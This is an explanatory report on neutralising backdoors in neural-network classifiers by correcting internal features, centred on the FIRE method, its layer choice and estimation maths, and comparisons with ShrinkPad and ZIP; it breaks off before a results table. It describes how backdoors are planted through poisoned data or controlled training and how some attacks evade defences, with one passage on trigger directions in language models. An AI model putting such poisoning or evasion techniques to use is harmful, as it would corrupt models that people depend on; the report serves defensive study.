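# Neutralising neural network backdoors by correcting internal features, without retraining

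## What a backdoor is and when its effect can be repaired in the features

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network acquires in training and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, usually one fixed label, called the target class. It works normally on all other inputs. Unlike a backdoor in ordinary software, which is typically a concealed piece of code that accepts a secret password, a neural network's backdoor can't be found as separate code, because it is stored in the same weights that the network uses for its normal task.

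Most defences clean the training data, retrain the network or reject suspicious inputs. Feature repair leaves the training unchanged and instead modifies the network's features, or activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for an input. A triggered input should then get the output it would have had without the trigger.

### How a sticker becomes a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor into a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the images from a set of 8,612 photographs of U.S. traffic signs and added a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, to the bottom of the sign in each copy. They labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit" and trained the classifier on the originals and copies together. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels,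 so the classifier learns to label a stop sign with the added picture as a speed limit.

With a yellow square as the sticker, the backdoored network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It mistook 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square for speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

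A user who receives this network will normally test it on held-back photographs whose labels she knows. None of them shows the sticker, so the test never sets off the backdoor, however many such photographs she uses. The accuracy for each class did show faint signs of the backdoor. On speed-limit signs without a sticker, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the backdoor used the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it used a picture of a bomb. But to notice that drop, the user would need a network without the backdoor for comparison, and she does not have one.

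A weak attacker controls only some of the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 was enough for an attack that worked more than 90% of the time. A stronger attacker trains the network himself, as a contractor or as the publisher of a pretrained model, and can change the training procedure or even set weights by hand. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, sensibly recommend that research on attacks assume a weak attacker, to show how little an attack needs, and that research on defences assume a strong one. The strongest attacker also knows which defence will be used and designs the backdoor to survive it.

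Triggers come in many forms. Four recur throughout the literature on repair:

- BadNets, the patch attack just described, covers a small part of the image with a fixed picture.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a fixed pattern into the image at partial strength.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the whole image very slightly along a smooth, fixed distortion field and adds no new content.
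- InputAware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image.

WaNet and InputAware show what an attacker can do by controlling training. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran added training images with other, random warps and kept their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would activate the backdoor. For InputAware, they trained the classifier and the trigger generator together, and gave images carrying another image's trigger their true labels. Both attacks almost always succeed on GTSRB, a 43-class benchmark of German traffic signs. WaNet reached 98.97% accuracy on ordinary signs and 98.78% attack success on warped ones; InputAware reached 99.27% accuracy and 99.84% attack success. The InputAware network still correctly labelled 96.80% of images that carried a trigger made for a different image.

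### Computing the output from corrected features

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's numbers as its input. Cut the network after some layer and call the front part h and the rest g. The front part turns an image x into features h(x), and the rest turns those features into one score per class, of which the largest decides the label. The whole network is then

f(x) = g(h(x)).

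The cut can fall after any layer, as long as no side connection runs around it.

Write T(x) for the image x with the trigger added. The trigger changes the features by

b(x) = h(T(x)) − h(x),

the displacement. The network's output on the triggered image is therefore g(h(x) + b(x)). Since g has no other input, everything the sticker does to the label passes through b(x). Suppose the defender had a correction r that undid the displacement exactly, so that r(h(T(x))) = h(x). Then

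g(r(h(T(x)))) = g(h(x)) = f(x),

which is the network's output for the same stop sign without its sticker. Feature repair in general means running h, correcting the result and running g on the corrected features.

In practice the defender never has h(x), because the sign arrives with the sticker on it, so she has to estimate the correction from other inputs. The estimate need not be exact. It only has to bring the features back to a region where g gives the right label. Even a perfect correction leaves the network's ordinary mistakes in place. If the network would have misread the sign without the sticker, it will still misread it after the correction. Accuracy on trigger-free images is therefore a natural benchmark for how much a repair can recover.

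This works only if the displacement is regular enough across inputs that a few examples reveal it, and if the features at the cut still contain the evidence that the sign is a stop sign. If the cut comes so late that a stickered stop sign and a real speed limit sign have the same features, no correction can separate them. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning in *Kill it with FIRE* to argue that repair works best at the earliest layer where the trigger produces a stable shift, before later layers discard the image's content.

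Clean inputs pose another difficulty, because the features of an ordinary sign were never displaced, and subtracting a displacement shifts them away from where they should be. The defender therefore needs either a way to tell which inputs to correct or a correction mild enough to apply to every input.

### Three measures of success

Three numbers describe a backdoored network, before or after a defence. Let y be an image's true label and t the target class, and consider the triggered images with y ≠ t.

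- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly, Pr[f(x) = y].
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, Pr[f(T(x)) = t].
- Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label, Pr[f(T(x)) = y].

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, calls the third quantity "robust accuracy", while *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "source inference accuracy".

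An image gets only one label, so attack success and poisoned accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%. They can add up to much less. The missing share consists of triggered inputs that escaped the target class and still came out wrong. Here is an invented count for 100 stop signs with stickers, where "speed limit" is the target:

| | Speed limit | Stop | Warning | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy |
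|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96 | 4 | 0 | 96% | 4% |
| Defence A | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0% | 30% |
| Defence B | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5% | 90% |

The first row is close to what Ahlers and colleagues measured for a BadNets backdoor on GTSRB, which was 96.13% attack success and 3.73% poisoned accuracy. Defence A is perfect and better than defence B on attack success alone, but a car relying on it would fail to recognise 70 of the 100 stop signs.

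The same reversal appears in published results. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) compares defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One trigger was a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. The paper's own method, MMDF, cut attack success to 0.45%, but poisoned accuracy was 67.35%, so about a third of the triggered images were put in another wrong class. I-BAU, an older method that retrains the network, left attack success higher, at 3.16%, but recovered the true label for 84.59% of the triggered images. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 89.12% for MMDF and 89.62% for I-BAU.

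Part of the explanation is that when MMDF detects a triggered input, it rules out the class the original network predicted and picks the best of the others. A detected input can therefore never be assigned the target class, but this is little evidence that the class chosen instead is correct.

The number of classes also affects recovery. In the BackdoorBench results, Wu and colleagues found that the missing share was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and larger on GTSRB (43 classes), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). With more classes, an input that is no longer assigned to the target class can still be misclassified in more ways, so a recovery figure from a ten-class test probably overstates how well a method would work on a larger problem.

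### Where feature repair ends and retraining begins

Feature repair here covers three kinds of intervention. The first keeps every trained weight frozen and applies a correction during the forward pass, the computation that takes an input through the network. The method of Li and colleagues is of this kind because it resets some stored means and standard deviations, which are statistics rather than trained weights. The second inserts a small extra layer into the frozen network and trains only that layer. The third uses a formula, with no training steps, to edit a weight matrix so that its output has no component along a chosen direction. This changes the weights, but it has the same effect as removing that component from the features on every pass.

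Fine-tuning, unlearning and pruning are outside the scope of this report. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data, and a defender may have too little of it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning with NAD on 200 clean images reduced clean accuracy on the chessboard-attacked network from 91.26% to 81.28%. Unlearning trains the network to give correct labels despite the trigger, so it can't help a defender who cannot change the weights of a deployed model, as in Ahlers and colleagues. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and it can reduce accuracy without fully removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, and an attack that scrambled traffic-sign labels still succeeded 35% of the time. Rejecting suspicious inputs avoids these problems, but it provides no prediction when one is needed, such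 as when a car approaches a stop sign.

Retraining can give better results than feature repair. In the chessboard test, I-BAU did better than the clipping methods on clean accuracy and recovery, though it used 100 clean images and they used 50. Retraining is worth considering for a defender who has enough data, computing time and permission to change the weights. The case for feature repair is strongest when the defender lacks one of these.

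### Choosing a method by what the defender holds

The defender's resources limit her choice of method more than anything else. Almost every method needs a clean reference set, a small collection of inputs known to be free of triggers, so the remaining choice depends on what else she has.

| The defender holds | Method that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged inputs, which a detector has marked as probably triggered | Estimate the trigger direction, the average displacement, and subtract it while the model runs | Ahlers and colleagues use flagged inputs and 100 clean images |
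| The trigger itself, or a reconstruction of it | Add it to clean inputs, compare features with and without it, then remove the direction or restore the clean activation statistics | Li and colleagues use a reconstructed trigger and a tenth of the test set |
| Only clean inputs | Clip activations to learned limits, or train a small filter layer | Wang and colleagues clip using 50 clean images |

The middle row depends on trigger inversion, the search for a change to the input that sends many images to one class. This search is most promising when a single patch works on every image. In their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that inversion tools are effective against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers that differ from input to input. Nguyen and Tran designed InputAware to exploit that weakness, and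 Neural Cleanse, a standard inversion test, did not detect it. If the defender suspects this kind of trigger and has a working detector, flagged inputs are a better starting point because they contain the real trigger, so she does not have to guess its form.

Clean inputs alone are the easiest resource for the defender to obtain. Clipping does not require the defender to know the trigger, the target class or whether there is a backdoor, and the mitigation step in *MM-BD* (2022) likewise needs only a small number of clean samples. But the correction also changes networks that have no backdoor. When Wang and colleagues clipped a CIFAR-10 network that nobody had attacked, its clean accuracy fell from 91.41% to 87.47%. Li and colleagues would therefore test for a backdoor first and repair the network only if the test finds one, which avoids that loss but makes the defence depend on the detector.

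## Estimating how a trigger moves features, and at which layer

Ahlers and colleagues built their repair method, FIRE, on the hypothesis that at some layer of a backdoored network, the trigger adds nearly the same vector to the features of every input. If so, the defender can estimate that vector from other images and subtract it.

Let h_ℓ(x) be the features after layer ℓ, and b_ℓ(x) the displacement there. Each displacement splits into the average over all inputs, b̄_ℓ, and a remainder e_ℓ(x) that belongs to the single input:

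b_ℓ(x) = b̄_ℓ + e_ℓ(x).

Subtracting the average from the triggered features leaves

h_ℓ(T(x)) − b̄_ℓ = h_ℓ(x) + e_ℓ(x).

The repaired features therefore differ from the clean ones only by the remainder, and the hypothesis is that at some layer this remainder is too small to change the label. Whether it holds depends on the length of each image's shift as well as its direction. If a trigger moved every image's features in the same direction but moved some twice as far as others, subtracting the average shift would overcorrect some images and undercorrect others. Still, no other fixed vector leaves a smaller mean squared remainder than the average.

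In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) call the same displacement the "trigger-activated change". They average it over inputs because earlier work on pruning had found that a given trigger tends to activate similar neurons whatever the image.

### Estimating the direction from pairs, centroids or corrupted copies

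The most direct estimate needs pairs, meaning the same image with and without the trigger. A defender can make pairs if she knows the trigger or has reconstructed it. With N of them, she averages the displacements:

b̂_pair = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(T(x_i)) − h_ℓ(x_i)].

More often she has flagged inputs whose clean versions she has never seen, and a clean reference set of unrelated images. She can then average the features of each set and take the difference between the two averages, or centroids:

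b̂_diff = μ_trig − μ_clean.

Here is an invented example with three images and a layer that has only two features.

| Image | Clean features | Triggered features | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.2, 3.0) | (0.2, 3.0) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1.9, 4.1) | (−0.1, 3.1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0.2, 4.9) | (0.2, 2.9) |
| Average | (1, 1) | (1.1, 4.0) | (0.1, 3.0) |

With all three clean images in the reference set, the centroid difference is (1.1, 4.0) − (1, 1) = (0.1, 3.0), the same as the paired estimate. Removing image 3 from the reference set moves the clean centroid to (1.5, 0.5) and the estimate to (−0.4, 3.5), although the trigger has not changed.

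The error comes from a mismatch in content. The triggered set still contains image 3, which is low on the first feature and high on the second, and the clean set no longer does. So the centroid difference now includes part of what distinguishes image 3 from the other two images. In general,

b̂_diff = b̂_pair + (μ_twins − μ_clean),

where b̂_pair is the average displacement of the triggered images and μ_twins is the centroid they would have had without the trigger. In the example the second term is (1, 1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the correct direction from image 1 gives (1.1, 0.0), close to its clean features of (1, 0). Subtracting the mistaken one gives (1.6, −0.5).

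If both sets are random samples from the same source, the mismatch shrinks as they grow. Ahlers and colleagues found that, for most attacks, accuracy levelled off with about ten clean images. But a lasting difference between the sources does not average out, and one almost always exists because an attacker has no reason to put a trigger on an image that already belongs to the target class. The flagged inputs will therefore mostly lack that class, while an ordinary reference set contains it. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, the estimate then includes a tenth of the gap between the target class and all the others, and subtracting it moves each repaired image slightly towards the target class. The defender can avoid this by identifying the target class from the labels the network gives to flagged inputs and leaving it out of the reference set.

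A related problem arises in language models, where Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that the difference between average activations with and without a trigger overlaps with the directions that control refusal, so it doesn't isolate the trigger's effect.

The mismatch is worst when only one image is flagged. The estimate is then the whole vector from the clean centroid to that image, so subtracting it puts the image exactly on the centroid, whatever the image showed. Ahlers and colleagues encountered this with Blind, an attack that plants the backdoor through the code that computes the training loss. The network happened to assign the clean centroid to the target class, so poisoned accuracy on the first repaired image was zero.

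Comparing each flagged image with a corrupted copy of itself avoids the mismatch, because both copies show the same thing. Ahlers and colleagues corrupt the image by blurring it and shifting its colours. If A(x) is the corrupted version of x, the estimate is

b̂_aug = (1/N) Σ [h_ℓ(T(x_i)) − h_ℓ(A(T(x_i)))].

This estimate relies on the corruption damaging the trigger more than the content, which earlier work had found to be common. If blurring erased the sticker and changed nothing else in the features, the blurred copy would have the features of the clean sign, and the estimate would equal b̂_pair. If the trigger survives the blurring, both copies have nearly the same features, so the estimate is close to zero and subtracting it does almost nothing. If the blur removes only half of the displacement, the estimate is half as long as it should be. The estimate also includes any damage the blur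 does to the sign itself.

Ahlers and colleagues point out that a network trained with augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can become insensitive to those alterations. This is a weakness because augmentation is routine in training image classifiers, and an attacker who controls training can choose the alterations.

FIRE mixes the two estimates that do not require pairs:

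b̂ = λ b̂_diff + (1 − λ) b̂_aug, with λ between 0 and 1.

Ahlers and colleagues set λ to 0.5, and the mixture did better than corrupted copies alone. The reason is easiest to see with a single flagged image, where subtracting b̂ gives

λ μ_clean + (1 − λ) h_ℓ(A(T(x))).

At λ = 0.5, the repaired features are the midpoint between the clean centroid and the blurred copy. Only the blurred copy has information about the sign, so the repaired features keep some evidence of what the sign was. With more flagged images, the content of individual signs averages out of b̂_diff and the estimate gets closer to the trigger's own effect.

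A defender with no flagged inputs can still get an estimate, though only for the features just before the final classification layer. Iwahana and colleagues look for the shortest vector s that would move every clean reference image into class k when added to its features:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every class j ≠ k,

where w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. They solve this once for each class. The target class should need an unusually short vector, because backdoor training tends to pull its boundary towards the clean images of other classes. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average, and the next shortest was only 0.44 below it. The method picked out the right class for all six attacks on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10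 the resulting vector correlated strongly with the true displacement. Iwahana and colleagues then use the vector to fine-tune the network, so their results do not show how well subtracting it would work.

### Which layer to correct

To study the choice of layer separately from the problem of estimation, Ahlers and colleagues assumed access to the triggers. For each backdoored network, they made 100 pairs and computed b̂_pair at five points, after the first convolution and after each of the network's four blocks. They then subtracted it at one point at a time. They tested BadNets, Blended, WaNet, InputAware and Blind, along with Bpp, which reduces the precision of an image's colours, and FTrojan, which alters its frequency content. They ran all seven attacks on PreActResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and with GTSRB, and on the deeper PreActResNet34 with CIFAR-10.

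The table gives poisoned accuracy for four of the attacks on PreActResNet18 and CIFAR-10, in percent and rounded to one decimal place.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | No repair | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
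| InputAware | 91.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

The choice of layer hardly matters for BadNets until the last block. Blended is easiest to correct at the start and gets steadily harder to correct in later blocks. Correcting WaNet early is nearly useless, but correction works well from the second block. InputAware has to be corrected at the last block.

Much of this pattern follows from how each trigger changes the pixels. Blended replaces an image x with (1 − a)x + ap, where p is the fixed pattern and a its strength. The pixels change by a(p − x), and the average change is a(p − x̄), where x̄ is the average image. Subtracting that average leaves

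(1 − a)x + a x̄,

which is the original image, slightly faded and mixed with a little of the average image. The pattern is gone. A convolution is a linear operation, so the same arithmetic holds for the features after the first convolution, and the network can still classify the faded image almost as well as before. Later layers are not linear. They react to the pattern differently depending on what lies beneath it, which makes the remainder e_ℓ(x) larger.

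WaNet only moves pixels a short distance, so the change at any point depends on the neighbouring pixels in that image. These changes largely cancel over many images, so there is little to subtract at the first convolution. By the second block, the network has presumably turned the different pixel changes into a common response to the warp, which the average can capture. InputAware generates a different pattern for each image, and in this network its triggers produce a common feature shift only near the output.

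In 10 of the 21 settings in their table, Ahlers and colleagues found a direction that recovers the true label to within one point of clean accuracy, though they write that they did so in over half. One of the ten is Blind on GTSRB, where the attack had failed to train properly. The network's clean accuracy was only 57.28%, and 41.23% of triggered images got their true label without any repair. The largest shortfalls were also on GTSRB, at 13.41 points for InputAware and 11.84 for Bpp.

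These figures are for the best layer in each setting, and finding that layer required the true labels of triggered images, which a defender doesn't have. Picking one layer in advance is risky because recovery at the same layer varies widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, correcting features at the second block recovers at least 75% of triggered images for six of the seven attacks, but only 8.84% for InputAware. On GTSRB, the same block recovers 96.14% for WaNet and only 49.57% for Blended. FIRE avoids a fixed choice by trying the layers in order while the network runs.

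According to Ahlers and colleagues, the best depth depends mainly on the attack and much less on the dataset or architecture. Their results are consistent with this, but the two networks they compared are closely related. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) found that architecture had a strong effect in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and a backdoor can make it label a car's pixels as road. Evidence of the original class often survived inside the network after the output had changed. In DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, Brosch and Maag could read this evidence from the last stage of the backbone, the part that extracts features. In SegFormer, a transformer, they had to combine several blocks to read it. For transformers that classify whole images, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) again found that fixed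 triggers respond best to steering in the earliest layers, with a less clear pattern for triggers that vary by input.

### Why detection favours a later layer

Earlier work on detecting triggered inputs seems to suggest a different depth. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, found that triggered and clean images differ most in the second half of the network. At every layer, they computed the centroid of the target class's clean images and measured its cosine similarity to the features of other clean images from that class and of triggered images that the network had assigned to it. The gap between the two groups widened with depth up to what they call the critical layer, then closed as the trigger drew the triggered images towards the target class.

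Their detector adds up the similarities at three late layers and flags an image whose total is unusually low. They also tried each layer of a ten-layer ResNet18 by itself on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet images detected (%) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 68.82 | 98.08 | 59.82 | 0.00 |
| InputAware images detected (%) | 61.09 | 78.65 | 88.81 | 99.65 | 99.10 | 2.36 |

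Detection and repair both work best at a late layer for InputAware, but not for WaNet. Ahlers and colleagues corrected WaNet best after the second of four blocks, about halfway through a very similar network. The detector found almost none of the warped images at about that depth.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Jebreel and colleagues compare a triggered stop sign with real speed limit signs. Repair depends on the difference between the triggered stop sign and the same stop sign without its trigger. If μ_t is the centroid of the target class, then

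μ_t − h_ℓ(T(x)) = [μ_t − h_ℓ(x)] − b_ℓ(x).

The bracketed term is the ordinary difference between stop signs and speed limit signs, and it can be large at a layer where the trigger has barely moved the features. Detection works best at a layer where real speed limit signs cluster around their centroid and triggered stop signs are still outside that cluster. The displacement can vary from image to image, as long as triggered images fall beyond the detection threshold. Repair needs a displacement that is nearly the same for every image, and the original sign must still be identifiable from the features. WaNet meets both conditions for repair in the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than those where its images are easy to detect.

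Jebreel and colleagues predict that the critical layer will be either the layer that contributes most to assigning clean images to their class, or one of the two layers before it. This held for every attack they show except WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2. A defender could use this rule to choose where to run a detector, but it is poor guidance on where to subtract.

Features near the end of the network work poorly for both detecting triggered images and correcting them. Jebreel and colleagues found that, for BadNets on GTSRB, triggered images and real target-class images had similar features just before the classifier. Their detector caught 1.31% of triggered images when it used those features, compared with 99.99% when it used features from its usual layers. Ahlers and colleagues found that every attack except InputAware was harder to correct after the fourth block than after the third,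 in all three configurations.

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) studied the features just before the classifier in CIFAR-10 networks. Yu found the main directions of displacement between paired features and projected them out, which removes everything a feature vector has along those directions. This worked well only against BadNets. Even with perfect pairs, attack success stayed at 68.3% for WaNet, 88.8% for Blended and 94.1% for SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the image.

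Finding the right direction is therefore not enough. The final layer gives each class a score, and the prediction leaves the target class only when

m < δ_t + δ_o,

where m is the target's lead over the best other class before the projection, δ_t is how far the projection lowers the target's score, and δ_o is how far it raises the best score among the other classes. Suppose the target leads by 10. If the projection lowers its score by 6 and raises the best rival by 1, the target still leads by 3. Yu also found that the trigger's direction at this point almost coincides with the direction the classifier uses to recognise the target class. A stickered stop sign and a real speed limit sign are then high on the same direction, so removing it also takes away evidence that real speed limit signs need.

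Iwahana and colleagues chose this same layer, arguing that the effects of all earlier layers accumulate there and act directly on the classification. This suits their task, because they add the vector to clean features to imitate a triggered image, and the result only has to end up in the target class. A repair has to recover the correct class from among all the others, which takes information about the image that may no longer be present at that layer. When subtraction at a late layer does raise poisoned accuracy, the reason may be only that the network stops ever predicting the target class, as Karayalçin and colleagues suggest for their transformers.

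### When one direction is not enough

Under InputAware, the shift depends on the input, so even with the real triggers and the best layer, Ahlers and colleagues' repair fell about 3 points short of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.41 points short on GTSRB. More pairs would make the average more exact but would not reduce the remainder e_ℓ(x), because the shift itself varies between images.

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) describes attacks in which up to ten independent attackers poison the same training set, leaving several triggers in one network. In a parallel attack, each attacker puts a trigger on a separate share of the data. In a sequential attack, they stack their triggers on the same images. A hybrid attack combines the two.

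Parallel triggers can make the average displacement useless. Suppose one trigger moves features by (0.1, 3.0), as in the earlier example, and another moves them by (3.0, 0.0). If half the flagged images carry each trigger, the average displacement is (1.55, 1.5), which matches neither. Subtracting it from the triggered features of image 1 gives (−0.35, 1.5), when the clean features were (1, 0). The repair removes only half of the trigger's shift in the second feature and adds an unrelated shift in the first. Collecting more flagged images doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong vector.

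Stacked triggers are easier to handle if every flagged image carries all of them, since their combined effect may still be one consistent shift. But that shift would be too large for an image that carries only one trigger. Ahlers and colleagues tested a single backdoor in each network and leave to future work backdoors that need several shifts, possibly at different layers. Defending against these would require a separate direction for each trigger and a way to tell which trigger a flagged image carries.

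## Subtracting the trigger direction while the model runs

In the layer study, Ahlers and colleagues had the real triggers and could check which layer worked best. A defender running FIRE knows neither the trigger nor the best layer, so FIRE estimates a direction at several layers from the flagged inputs and updates these estimates as more flagged inputs arrive.

### What happens to each flagged input

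Before deployment, the defender runs her clean reference images through the network, 100 of them by default, and stores their average features μ_clean at each candidate layer. When a flagged image x arrives, FIRE goes through these steps:

1. Run the network normally and note the label y. If the attack has worked, y is the target class.
2. Make a corrupted copy A(x) by blurring the image and shifting its colours.
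3. At the earliest candidate layer, add the features of x to a running average m, and the features of A(x) to a second running average m_aug.
4. Estimate the trigger direction as b̂ = λ(m − μ_clean) + (1 − λ)(m − m_aug), with λ = 0.5.
5. Subtract it from the features, h̃ = h(x) − α b̂, with α = 1, and run the rest of the network on h̃.
6. If the new label differs from y, output the new label and stop. Otherwise repeat steps 3 to 5 at the next layer. If no layer changes the label, output y.

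The running averages do not require stored images. After the n-th image, m becomes m + (h(x) − m)/n, so each layer needs only two vectors, a counter and its clean centroid.

Suppose the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. FIRE subtracts its estimate of the trigger direction after the first convolution, but the label is still "speed limit". It then subtracts a different estimate after the first block, and the label becomes "stop". FIRE outputs this label without trying corrections at the remaining layers.

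Stopping the search once an image's label changes also affects later images, because the algorithm of Ahlers and colleagues updates a layer's averages only when the search reaches that layer. An image that gets a new label at the first convolution adds nothing to the averages in deeper layers. After ten flagged images, the second block's averages may include only three or four of them, the ones whose labels were hardest to change.

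### Why the first repair is poor and later ones improve

With a single flagged image, the centroid difference moves that image exactly onto the clean centroid, and the default mixture moves it halfway between the centroid and its own blurred copy. The same algebra can be extended to the whole stream. Let h_t be the features of the t-th flagged image at a layer that has seen all the images so far, and let m_(t−1) be the average of the flagged images before it. With α = 1, the repaired features are

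h̃_t = λ μ_clean + (1 − λ) m_aug + (1 − 1/t)(h_t − m_(t−1)).

The first two terms are averages. The last term represents how this image differs from the earlier ones. The trigger's common shift cancels out of it because h_t and m_(t−1) both contain that shift. The last term is zero for the first image. The second image keeps half of its difference from the previous one, and the tenth keeps 90% of its difference from the previous nine.

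With centroids alone (λ = 1), every first image gets the clean centroid's label, which for Blind was the target class. The InstantForget experiments had the same problem. Yu moved flagged features onto the average of all clean features, just before the final layer of CIFAR-10 networks, and 83.1% of triggered images still received the target label. When Yu left the target class out of the average, attack success was 7.1%. This supports leaving the target class out of the reference set, but doing so does not recover the first image's correct label, because Yu's method gives every flagged image the same features and therefore the same label.

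At λ = 0.5, the first repair depends on the blurred copy, so it should work better when the network can classify blurred images correctly. In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) found that blurring clean images reduced a backdoored network's accuracy from 82.31% to 58.19% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.53% to 95.98% on GTSRB. FIRE's first repairs also worked better on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the network gave the true label to an average of 21.8% of triggered images over seven attacks after the first repair. On GTSRB, the average was 55.6%.

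More images do not remove every error. Suppose blurring leaves a share ρ of the trigger's average displacement b̄ in place and does nothing else to the features, and suppose the clean reference set matches the flagged images in content. After many images the estimate settles at

b̂ = [1 − (1 − λ)ρ] b̄.

If half of the displacement survives blurring and λ is 0.5, the estimate is three quarters as long as it should be. A quarter of the displacement then remains in every repaired image, no matter how many images the model processes.

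### Adjusting the strength, or projecting instead

The strength α can compensate for an estimate of the wrong length. At α = 0 the features do not change, and at α = 1 FIRE subtracts the whole estimate. In the example just given, α = 4/3 would remove the full displacement. But the defender does not know ρ, and raising α above 1 also magnifies any part of the estimate unrelated to the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues used α = 1 throughout their main benchmark.

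Their projection variant chooses the strength separately for each image:

h̃ = h − [⟨h − μ_clean, b̂⟩ / ‖b̂‖²] b̂,

where ⟨u, v⟩ is the dot product and b̂ comes from the corrupted copies. The formula moves the image along b̂ until it is level with the clean centroid in that direction, and leaves everything at right angles to b̂ alone. Only the direction of b̂ matters, since doubling or halving its length gives the same result.

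The earlier two-feature example shows that either method can be more accurate. Image 1 had clean features (1, 0) and triggered features (1.2, 3.0), the trigger direction was (0.1, 3.0), and the clean centroid was (1, 1). Subtraction gives (1.1, 0.0), which is close to the clean features. Projection gives about (1.13, 1.0), because it sets the second feature to roughly the centroid's value even though this image's clean value was 0. If the estimated trigger direction is only half as long, (0.05, 1.5), subtraction gives (1.15, 1.5). Projection still gives about (1.13, 1.0), which is then closer to the clean features.

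On CIFAR-10, Ahlers and colleagues found that projection improved recovery for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan but could reduce it for InputAware and WaNet. The depth of the repair may explain the difference. Subtracting the true direction after the first convolution, where features describe local colours and edges, works for the three attacks that benefit from projection. InputAware and WaNet require subtraction at a later layer, where the direction is more likely to overlap with features that distinguish the classes. Setting every image to the same value along such a direction would erase evidence of its true class.

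### Two defences that change the image

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with two methods that alter the input image instead of the network's features. Neither method needs access to the network's internals.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) introduced ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels, places it at a random position, and pads it back to full size with black. This works because many backdoors depend on the trigger's exact position. When Li and colleagues moved a BadNets patch by two or three pixels, attack success fell from 100% to below 50%. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, shrinking by four pixels reduced attack success to 1.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. An attacker can easily evade ShrinkPad by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues tested this, the attack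 succeeded every time.

ZIP, the method of Shi and colleagues, blurs the image and then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. If A is the blurring and A† scales the result back up, any image x splits into two parts:

x = A†A x + (I − A†A) x.

Blurring keeps the first part and destroys the second, which is the fine detail. At each step, ZIP takes the coarse part from the blurred photograph, and the diffusion model fills in the detail. The model learned from ordinary pictures, so it is unlikely to redraw an artificial trigger. But the coarse part still comes from the triggered photograph. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the purified image contains A†A p, where p is the trigger pattern, so any of the trigger that survives blurring can still reach the network.

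Shi and colleagues also propose running a fast detector on a stream of images and purifying only those it flags. Ahlers and colleagues adopted this setting for their benchmark.

### Results on a stream of flagged images

The benchmark covers the same 21 settings as the layer study. The next table gives poisoned accuracy in percent for the 14 settings that use PreActResNet18. The last column gives the best result from the layer study for comparison.

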